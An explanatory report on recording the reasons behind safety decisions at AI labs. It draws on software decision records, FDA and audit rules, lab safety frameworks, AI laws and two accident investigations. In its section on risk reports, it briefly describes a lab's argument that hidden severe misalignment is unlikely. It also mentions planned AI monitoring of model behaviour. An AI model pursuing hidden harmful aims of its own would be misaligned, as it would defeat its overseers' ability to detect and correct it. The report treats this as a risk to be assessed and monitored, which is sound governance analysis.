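# Recording the reasons for safety decisions at AI labs: does it help later accountability?

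## What a decision record contains and what it is for

A decision record is a dated document that states what a company decided, who decided it, on what evidence and why. Companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide whether to train a model, release it or hold it back, and what their published safety commitments require in a particular case. Auditors, incident investigators and people checking whether a company still keeps its commitments often judge those decisions later, and they can use the record to do so.

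Much of the information in a decision record survives without special effort, because a release leaves traces in announcements, test results and computer systems. The reasons for the decision are easier to lose, and it is an open question whether writing them down at the time helps later accountability enough to justify the effort.

There is little research on the question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews risk management for advanced AI stage by stage, but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the scope manageable. No published trial seems to have compared AI developers that record their reasons with developers that don't. The working models for such records come from software engineering, financial auditing and drug regulation.

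### Reasons, results and logs

The rationale of a decision is the set of reasons for it: the evidence the deciders relied on, the assumptions they made, the options they rejected and their answers to objections. The term has also been used in design research, where WPI's *What is Design Rationale?* gives it much the same meaning, covering justification, alternatives and trade-offs as well as reasons.

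An outcome-only record might read "released 2 March, score below the limit, approved". Records like this are a familiar problem in engineering. The Design Rationale Group (2010) at MIT observed that design teams know what they designed but often don't know why it is the way it is or which alternatives were rejected.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. At an AI developer, a log can show who started a training run, when, on which data and with which version of the code. Software writes most of it automatically. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), the usual tools for tracking model development record this kind of detail well but often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. The paper gives the hypothetical example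 of a bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was live and who had authorised it, but the answer is scattered over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes storing approvals and waivers, with their reasons, in the same time-stamped trail as the technical events. A single system can therefore hold both the log of events and the record of decisions.

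AI agents make it easier to confuse a system's logs with a record of the company's decisions, because agents also produce reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to log tool use, outputs and "reasoning traces", including the plans an agent rejected. Such a trace helps explain what the agent did during a task, but not why the company thought the agent was safe enough to release.

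A contemporaneous record dates from before or during the decision, when nobody knows the results. An after-the-fact justification comes later and may differ from the actual reasons for the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for decision records at AI companies, calls for the record to exist before anyone acts on the decision. It argues that if staff log a challenge only afterwards, the record shows that somebody heard the dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

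### The simplest template in use

Software teams have a short form for this, the architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). It is a text file of one or two pages about a single design choice. Nygard meant it to help newcomers, because a new developer who can't find the reason for a puzzling old decision must either accept or reverse it blindly. A team that accepts too many decisions this way becomes afraid to change anything, and a blind reversal may break something whose purpose everyone has forgotten.

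Below its title, the template has four parts:

- Context: the forces at play, whether technical, political or social, in neutral language.
- Decision: the team's response, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- Status: proposed, accepted, or superseded by a later record.
- Consequences: all the expected effects, including the unwelcome ones.

*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) gives a short example of a decision record. A team that needs food data for an application chooses to use an outside service rather than build its own database. Under consequences, the team lists two benefits, quick set-up and thousands of ready-made entries, and three drawbacks: fees, possible delays, and an application that fails whenever the service does.

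When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. This rule probably matters more for accountability than any of the headings, because it lets a later reader see what the team believed on a given date.

Nygard's form, though, has no separate place for rejected options, objections or the name of the person who decided. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) think the form is popular because it is easy to adopt, but less expressive for decisions of medium or high complexity. Releasing a model with possibly dangerous abilities is surely such a decision.

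### The fields of a full record

Longer templates, such as MADR, fill most of the gaps. *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (ZIO, 2022) goes through MADR section by section. The 33 students in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues did better overall with Nygard's form, but several found that MADR explained the reasons more fully. A full record for an AI release, borrowing partly from auditors and regulators, would have eight fields: the question, the options, the evidence, the assumptions, the objections with replies, the decision-maker, the date, and the conditions for reopening the decision.

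The question being decided is a substantive part of the record. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a decider has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the decision to be making rather than some other. A decider can understand the first three well and still answer the wrong question. For example, a lab that asks only whether the model is under the limit may never consider whether to release it to a few vetted customers first.

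Options belong in the record only if somebody took them seriously. ZIO warns against "pseudo-alternatives", which pad out a list and help nobody choose.

Auditing offers a useful test for the evidence in a record. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires an auditor's papers to enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The papers must also include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion. Applied to an AI lab, the test would be whether a competent outside evaluator could follow the reasoning from the document. Where papers are missing, the PCAOB lets an oral explanation clarify other written evidence, but not replace it.

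Assumptions are claims the deciders accepted without showing they were true. Barrett and colleagues add a register of what the decider does not understand. For each entry, the decider judges how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. If the decision depends on a gap in their understanding, they must close the gap, give reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

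A binding rule, section 10.70 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to record internal objections. According to the text on FindLaw, the file on every significant decision must record important differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. Any employee working on the matter may add a memorandum of personal views. Authors must date and sign their documents. Nobody may alter or remove a document afterwards, so any later changes of view must go into a new document.

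Rosenbacke and colleagues want the decider field to name a person with the authority to decide, since responsibility is weaker when a committee shares it. The last field, the conditions for reopening, comes from *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide on Martin Fowler's software site, which recommends noting how confident the team is and which changes should lead it to reconsider. The guide also suggests that writing the record may be worth more than the document itself, because it brings disagreements into the open. This benefits the people deciding and is separate from any benefit to later investigators. It may shrink as AI tools take over the drafting. Participants in a discussion run by van Heesch and colleagues described such drafting as one of their most common uses of AI.

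These models of record-keeping fit an AI lab imperfectly. A software team can often undo a bad choice, and a financial auditor applies settled standards to events that have already happened. A lab releasing a model may be unable to undo the release, and may have to judge future risks without settled standards. The lab also has many decisions to record besides releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and would extend records to earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

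### An invented release

In this invented example, a lab tests a new model, A, on 200 tasks that measure a dangerous capability. Model A solves 36 tasks, or 18%. The lab's limit is 20%, so it releases the model. Some months later, a better-equipped team repeats the test, allowing more attempts and better tools, and model A solves 54 tasks, or 27%. By then, the lab is preparing model B, which it judges against a limit of 25%.

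The outcome-only record for A contains the date, the score, the limit and the word "passed". The one for B has the same entries, with a limit of 25%.

The full record for A begins with the question of whether to offer the model to the public now. It lists two alternatives, a restricted release and six more weeks of testing. The evidence is that A completed 36 of 200 tasks, with one attempt at each. The record then gives the assumption behind the 20% limit. The lab's specialists thought a true ability of 25% would be dangerous, and subtracted five points for whatever the testing might miss. One evaluator objected that a single attempt per task could hide much more than five points. The head of safety replied that extra attempts had added only three points to an earlier model's score, and promised to reopen the decision if any later test put A above 25%. The record ends with the head of safety's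 name and the date.

| Reader | Question | From the outcome-only record | From the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Was the score under the limit? | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor | Was the evidence strong enough to rely on? | No way to tell | Doubtful: 200 tasks, one attempt each |
| Incident investigator | Why did the lab not expect 27%? | No way to tell | It allowed five points for weak testing and needed at least nine |
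| Incident investigator | Did anyone warn of this? | No way to tell | Yes, and the decider gave a reason for going ahead |
| Person checking for drift | Did the limit change? | Yes, from 20% to 25% | Yes, from 20% to 25% |
| Person checking for drift | Did the standard behind it change? | No way to tell | It depends on the allowance for B, which the reader now knows to ask about |

The auditor's doubt comes from sampling error. If the 200 tasks are a fair sample of the capability, the standard error of the 18% score is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points. This gives a 95% range of roughly 13% to 23%, which includes the limit. Anyone who knows the number of tasks can do this calculation, but the outcome-only record doesn't give that number.

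The investigator has to be careful in using the 27% figure, because nobody had it in March. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a review should judge the decision, not its outcome, by asking whether the deciders disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. Here they more or less did all three. But their answer to the warning was weak because it rested on one earlier model, and the investigator can say so without relying on hindsight.

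The limit for B is the hardest part to interpret. The lab may have loosened its rule, as the two outcome-only records suggest, or it may only have adjusted the limit to account for better testing. The original standard was a true ability of 25%. If the new testing misses nothing, a limit of 25% keeps that standard. If it still misses three points, the same standard gives a limit of 22%, and 25% is looser. Nobody outside the lab could tell whether the standard had changed without knowing the reasons for the first limit.

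A decent log would also show that the testers allowed one attempt per task, but not that the head of safety knew of the objection, or where the 20% came from. Even the full record can't prove that the five-point allowance was the real reason for the limit, rather than a respectable one that somebody found later.

### Three uses, and the dispute over them

The three readers in the table want different things from a record, so a record that suits one may not suit another.

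An auditor checks whether a decision follows from the evidence and whether the lab kept to its own rules. An audit doesn't require an accident and often happens soon after the decision. An investigator starts from a known harm and works backwards to what the deciders knew and why the risk seemed acceptable to them, so the doubts they overruled can matter more than their reasons for the decision. Drift is a gradual departure from a commitment through small changes, exceptions or reinterpretations. Detecting it requires at least two records, perhaps written years apart, in terms that a reader can compare. The records for A and B might each satisfy an auditor but be useless for detecting drift if one gave its limit as a test score and the other as an estimate of true ability.

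Evidence for one use is therefore not evidence for the others. If an experiment finds that programmers understand a system better when they can read the designers' reasons, this gives some support to the audit use, because auditors also have to understand other people's work. It provides little evidence about drift. An accident investigator's complaint about missing reasons is evidence about investigations, and only about cases where something had already gone wrong.

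For all three uses, a record supplies answerability, the duty to explain a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that accountability also requires that a bad explanation can have consequences.

The case for recording reasons is that results tend to survive without a deliberate record, while reasons stay in the memories of people who forget, leave, or remember differently once they know the outcome. There are four main objections. Records may go unread, and the Design Rationale Group noted that the people who write them do the work for the benefit of those who come later. Records may also misstate the real reasons. Barrett and colleagues count post-hoc rationalisations and over-polished safety cases among the accounts that are very coherent because they omit awkward facts. Staff may be less candid if they expect an investigator or a court to read their words. Finally, logs, together with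 outsiders who have continuing access to the company, may matter more than anything a lab writes about its own motives.

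## What AI developers write down about safety decisions today

AI companies explain their safety decisions most fully in documents they write voluntarily. California law, and from January 2027 New York law, mostly requires the largest developers to describe their methods and results. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to giving more of their reasoning than either state's law requires, but signing is voluntary.

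### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as the newest, in force since 8 July. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 in February, it gave "transparency and accountability of our decision-making" as one of the aims.

The main record is the Risk Report, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires every three to six months. The factual part of each report covers which catastrophic risks the company considered, how its models did in tests, and what safeguards were in place. In the rest, the company must explain its reasoning. For each risk, it analyses what danger remains after the safeguards and whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold. It then makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining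 whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

The policy requires Anthropic to report more when industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on the argument that its models add little danger because competitors' models already impose most of it. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the company's judgement, and set out the benefits of carrying on. It must also describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

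A developer's written weighing of risks against benefits can be short. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report places the overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination on page 91, where the look back at earlier decisions and the appendices also begin. The four pages before that discuss the benefits of Anthropic's work. A brief conclusion may be reasonable if the earlier analysis found the risks to be very low, but anyone who later wants to know how much risk the company would have accepted, and for what benefit, will have less than a page to consult.

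The analysis of individual risks is much fuller. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, in eight numbered claims. One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour across the board and is unknown to the company. Four other claims support this one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. This comes close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If one of the four supporting claims later proves wrong, an investigator can see which conclusion depended on it.

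Published reasons can also show how thin the evidence was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the February report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had acknowledged on its policy page that month that confirming a model had not crossed this threshold now took more subjective judgement than it would like. A record of only the outcome would have omitted the survey.

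Risk Reports cover the evidence best of the eight fields in a full decision record. They are weaker on options, because the policy doesn't require the company to list the alternatives it rejected.

### Reasons written months later

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Reports don't accompany every release, but if Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than any it has already publicly analysed.

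Those analyses cover the model, not how the company reached its decision. For internal models, the policy requires each Risk Report to review the decisions made since the previous report to start using such models internally. The report must discuss how the company made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable given what the company has learned since.

The public account of a decision could arrive about seven months after the decision itself. Suppose the company starts using a model internally on the day after a report's coverage date. That report may come out 30 days later, and the next one, the first to cover the decision, six months after that. By then the people writing it know whether anything went wrong. Under the policy, they should also take new information into account, which is sensible for managing risk but makes it harder to tell what the decision-makers thought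 at the time.

Some records from the time of the decisions presumably exist. The policy puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of approving relevant development and deployment decisions, and the August report has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. But the policy doesn't specify what the officer must write down when approving a decision.

This matters most when the company acts on incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal under which the officer could, "and usually will", allow temporary internal use of a new model before the company had finished auditing its behaviour. The company then had to complete the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, but the policy's general duty to look back at internal deployments remains. The useful record of such a decision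 is the one made on the day of the temporary approval, because it would show what the officer expected the audit to find.

Retrospective reports can still reveal things that nobody outside the company would otherwise learn. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic admitted in its August report that the software that screens conversations for help with biological weapons had not been running on exchanges with contractors for 11 months. In the same report, the company downgraded a verdict it had given in February, and readers could see the change because the February verdict was in writing.

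Reviewers also have to track versions of their own work. METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of the February report, one of the text it originally received and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. It recommended that readers use the original review. Keeping both follows the same principle as marking an old software decision "superseded" and leaving it on file, except that here an outside reviewer kept the record.

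### Who decides and who reads the reasons

Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report and ask colleagues for criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They have to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, only after approving it, and must include their decisions and the internal feedback. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if the argument about competitors plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

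Version 3.4 gives different readers different amounts of the record:

- The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust get the report and the internal feedback.
- At least 200 employees get the final report without redactions.
- Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.
- Outside reviewers, when the company uses them, get a version with only the redactions needed to meet legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights.
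- The public gets a redacted version. The company has to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it.

The internal feedback is the part most like a record of objections, and it reaches the fewest people. The policy allows the company to use the feedback to improve the report, so an objection may change the text without the published version showing that anyone objected. It may also change nothing and stay in a file that only the company's leaders are sure to receive. The policy does not require a written reply, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration has to keep a record of how it resolved important differences of opinion.

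Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. In other cases, the company says it is working towards regular outside review, which it calls an experiment.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a reviewer can do with the fuller version. For its review of the August report, METR received a private copy and a good deal of other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. METR could disclose whether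 the company had done so, and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. A member of the public can't check the hidden evidence, but does at least know that a disagreement exists and what it is about. (METR published this review on 5 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access" as an embedded assessor.)

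The public still has to trust the company's choice of what to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, initially a sceptic, came to value the reports because the August one contained alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose. That approval depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this check. Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, gives an idea of what such checks find. The company reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A procedural reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report contains a risk-benefit determination,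 but does not assess whether that determination is any good.

### Reasons for changing goals, and the plan for logs

Some of Anthropic's clearest short records of reasons are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals. Each change has a date and usually an explanation. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic moved a deadline for experimental security work from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff and money for more general security improvements. In October it explained that it no longer routinely ran a check on samples of its training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. An outsider can test this explanation later by asking whether the existing reviews kept catching such problems.

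Other entries refer to reasoning that stays inside the company. On 29 March 2026, Anthropic staff finished an internal report on how long the company should keep customers' data for safety purposes. In May the company announced that it would not set a new public goal on the subject, saying that its other internal processes would keep the work moving. The report went to the company's leaders, and the public record includes the decision and a summary of the reasons but not the analysis.

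In the roadmap, Anthropic also aims to be moving towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, in which it has comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities. AI systems would search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. The policy adds another purpose, to find training processes or data that conflict with Claude's constitution, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave.

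Neither document mentions recording why people approved a training run or a release, or sets a period for keeping the logs. The roadmap also describes its goals as subject to change. If the plan succeeds, an investigator may be able to reconstruct in detail what happened to a model during development. The logs could also support or contradict a decision record, for instance by showing whether a test had finished before somebody signed the approval, but they would not show why that person signed.

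### The other large developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ in detail.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff send an internal Safety Advisory Group reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework commits OpenAI to document the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for deployment decisions, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

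On paper, this arrangement has one advantage over Anthropic's. One group recommends and the chief executive decides, so a file that preserves both the recommendation and the decision should show when the chief executive overruled the group. But the commitment to record reasoning applies to the group. The framework is less explicit about recording the chief executive's reasons for rejecting a recommendation, which are the reasons an investigator would most want to read.

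The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) relies on safety cases. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, the company prepares a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the argument adequate before the model's general release. The safety case records the company's reasons, probably more fully than meeting notes would, but it is an internal document. Outsiders see model cards and, for some models, a separate report on the framework's tests. These publications contain the company's conclusions and some of the evidence.

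Meta and xAI commit to less. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) describes how the company assesses severe risks and leaves release decisions to senior managers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relies heavily on numerical limits, including a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. A numerical limit is easy to audit, but a later change to it is hard to interpret without knowing the original reasons, as with the invented models A and B.

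### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. One way to show that they do is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter has a passage on reasons for proceeding, which is the closest thing in any of these rules to a full decision record. Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory has to send the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, a report that covers:

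- why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how it made the decision to proceed, and whether outsiders contributed.

The second item corresponds to the conditions for reopening a decision, which few other rules mention. In the model A example, the lab would have had to tell the regulator in advance that a later score above 25% would undermine its case.

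Signatories to the code must keep supporting documentation about the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. However, they don't have to hold this information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A company could comply with a file that it assembled years later from emails and minutes. The papers themselves would date from the time of the decisions, but the company would have chosen them, and written any narrative connecting them, afterward. The public gets at most a summary of the report to the AI Office.

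California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The law doesn't require them to give reasons for decisions made under the framework. For a new model, they must publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but they don't have to explain why they judged the results good enough.

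The law is stricter about redactions than most voluntary policies. A developer may remove trade secrets or security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the redacted text for five years. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate compliance document, so its more detailed commitments about reasons remain voluntary.

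New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it after the governor signed it, and the final text follows California's law closely. Large developers must publish a framework, justify material changes to it and report on new models. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A short deadline produces an account of the incident before the company has settled on an explanation, but it doesn't require the company to explain why it released the model.

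| Developer or law | Decision covered | Reasons required | Reader | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (voluntary) | Continuing to develop and deploy models; some internal deployments, in a later review | Analysis of each risk, and why the benefits justify it | Leaders and some staff in full; public with redactions | No period set |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework (voluntary) | Deploying models with dangerous capabilities | The advisory group's reasoning; published grounds for deployment | Leaders and board committee; summaries for staff; public with redactions | No period set |
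| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework (voluntary) | General release of a model at a critical level | A safety case | Governance body; public sees conclusions and some evidence | No period set |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under a binding law) | Putting a model on the EU market | Why the risks are acceptable, when that would cease to hold, and how the company decided | AI Office; public summary at most | Ten years for supporting documentation |
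| California SB 53 (binding) | Material changes to a framework | A justification | Public | Five years for redacted text |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | Material changes to a framework | A justification | Public | Largely follows SB 53 |

Several important decisions, such as holding a model back, fall outside all of these rules or only just inside them. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The public learned of this from an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed legislation on risk assessment, audits and the pace of development. None of the rules in the table specifically required an explanation, because most of them apply when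 a company releases something. The reasons for the pause will matter when it ends, because nobody can check whether the company waited long enough unless it has recorded what it was waiting for.

The rules also mostly don't cover smaller decisions made earlier in a model's development, such as how hard to push a model during a test. The EU code requires companies to keep track of key decisions, which may include some of these, but each company has to judge which decisions are key.

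Similar judgements determine whether many of the other duties apply. Anthropic has to publish an analysis of a new internal model only if it decides that the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones. California requires a justification only for a "material" change. If a company concludes that a model is not significantly riskier, or that a change is not material, these rules don't require it to publish that conclusion or its reasons.

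## The case for recording reasons: accidents whose investigators found them missing

The best evidence for writing reasons down comes from older industries that have had disasters. Official investigators looked for the reasons behind particular decisions after a rocket exploded in 1996, a nuclear reactor came close to an accident in 2002 and an oil well blew out in 2010. Some reasons were missing, and others were very hard to find. The investigators' reports make a strong case that records help explain disasters, and a weaker case that records prevent them.

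### Ariane 5: a reason that reviewers could not see

Ariane 5, a European rocket, exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the explosion to one number that was too large for the space the software gave it (Lions, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The number was related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Software in the guidance unit calculated it in a 64-bit format and then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. During the flight, the number exceeded that limit. Nothing in the code protected this conversion, so the software reported an error. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed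 unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

By then the calculation had no purpose. It was part of a routine that aligns the guidance unit before launch. Earlier Ariane rockets kept the routine running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The board wrote that this was "presumably" because they thought it unwise to change something that worked well on Ariane 4.

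The board did establish why the conversion had no protection. The engineers wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity, so they protected only four of the seven variables they found that could cause this kind of error. They left the other three unprotected because these seemed either physically limited or well within a safe margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 built up five times as fast as Ariane 4. The project partners had made the choice jointly. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables.

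The board's complaint about the record was quite narrow. It found no reference to the justification in the source code itself. It did not say that the justification was missing from the project's other documents, but it said there were so many of these that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". In its foreword, the board even praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents.

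A better record might have prevented this accident. The board thought that a statement of the guidance unit's limits, which it wanted to make compulsory for critical equipment, would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. The statement would have had to give reviewers something to check, such as "safe at Ariane 4 speeds", rather than a reassurance such as "large margin of safety". The supplier could also have found the fault without any record by feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data into the unit. The board recommended complete simulations before every mission and wanted engineers to give justification documents the same attention as code. It also wanted outsiders to join the reviews, and reviewers to consider the substance of the arguments instead of checking that somebody had done a verification.

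The board could do this itself for another decision, because the project could explain it. In 1992 the project decided to leave the real guidance units out of its full-system simulations. The board listed four reasons for this, including that the units had already passed their own tests and that the simulator couldn't match their precision. It accepted the reasons as technically valid, but said that a system test also has to show that the whole system works for its particular purpose, and that some loss of precision would have been acceptable to achieve this.

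AI developers also reuse tests, safeguards and safety arguments from earlier models. The Ariane 5 failure suggests that a record is most useful when it states the conditions under which a reason holds and is kept where the people building the next model will see it.

### Davis-Besse: a reason written a year late

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant in Ohio. In 2001 operators of similar reactors found cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In the worst case, a cracked nozzle could break off and let the cooling water escape. In August the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for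 30 March 2002.

NRC staff were unconvinced. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor regulation office put forward a draft order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, with a memo stating that adequate protection of the public could not be assured without the inspections. The draft went to the NRC's commissioners on 21 November, but eight days later the director let the plant run until 16 February in return for measures such as a slightly lower operating temperature. After the reactor shut down, workers found that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel lid. Only a thin inner lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, had kept the water in.

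Much of what is known about those eight days comes from interviews. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, reconstructed a meeting of 12 to 16 staff on 28 November. The person in charge first asked whether to accept FirstEnergy's offer or go ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. The second vote was only on whether a nozzle was likely to break off, or some other serious event to occur, before 16 February, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The change of question may have decided the outcome, but the NRC had no minutes of the meeting, no record of the votes and no list of who was there.

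On 4 December 2001 the NRC told FirstEnergy that a written assessment would follow. It sent the assessment on 2 December 2002, nine months after the hole was found, and called the delay an oversight.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that even this document did not fully explain the decision. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the staff had used five safety principles borrowed from the rules for changing a plant's licence. In September 2001 they thought Davis-Besse met only the first, which was to comply with inspection requirements. By 30 November, the inspector general found, they were telling the commissioners' assistants that the plant would definitely meet only the fourth, which was to keep any increase in risk minimal. GAO found no record of any discussion of how the staff's assessment had changed.

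The risk calculation is just as hard to interpret. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure that would drain cooling water at about 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under its guidance for licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse any that added more than 1 in 100,000. Officials defended the figure by saying that the extra operation would last only seven weeks, for which the estimate was 1 in 200,000. That was ten times the limit in the NRC's guidance on relaxing a plant's technical requirements. The officials later denied using that number, and GAO found nothing in the files to support their denial. One official told GAO that the estimate had justified the delay, while another had ignored it.

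GAO wrote that it "could not judge whether the agency's decision was reasonable", because the NRC had no specific guidance for such decisions and had documented so little. The inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part". The commissioners unanimously rejected this conclusion, and GAO later found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the NRC's position. A record from November 2001 might not have settled the question of motive, but it would have shown what safety argument the staff were relying on before anyone knew about the hole.

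The inspector general had better records of the shutdown order that the NRC drafted and then abandoned. The director later said in an interview that there had never been a sufficient regulatory basis for issuing it. But the draft order set out a basis in detail, the director had written in a memo that operation without an inspection was "unacceptable", and the agency's lawyers had raised no objection. Because these papers were written at the time, the inspector general could compare them with the director's later account.

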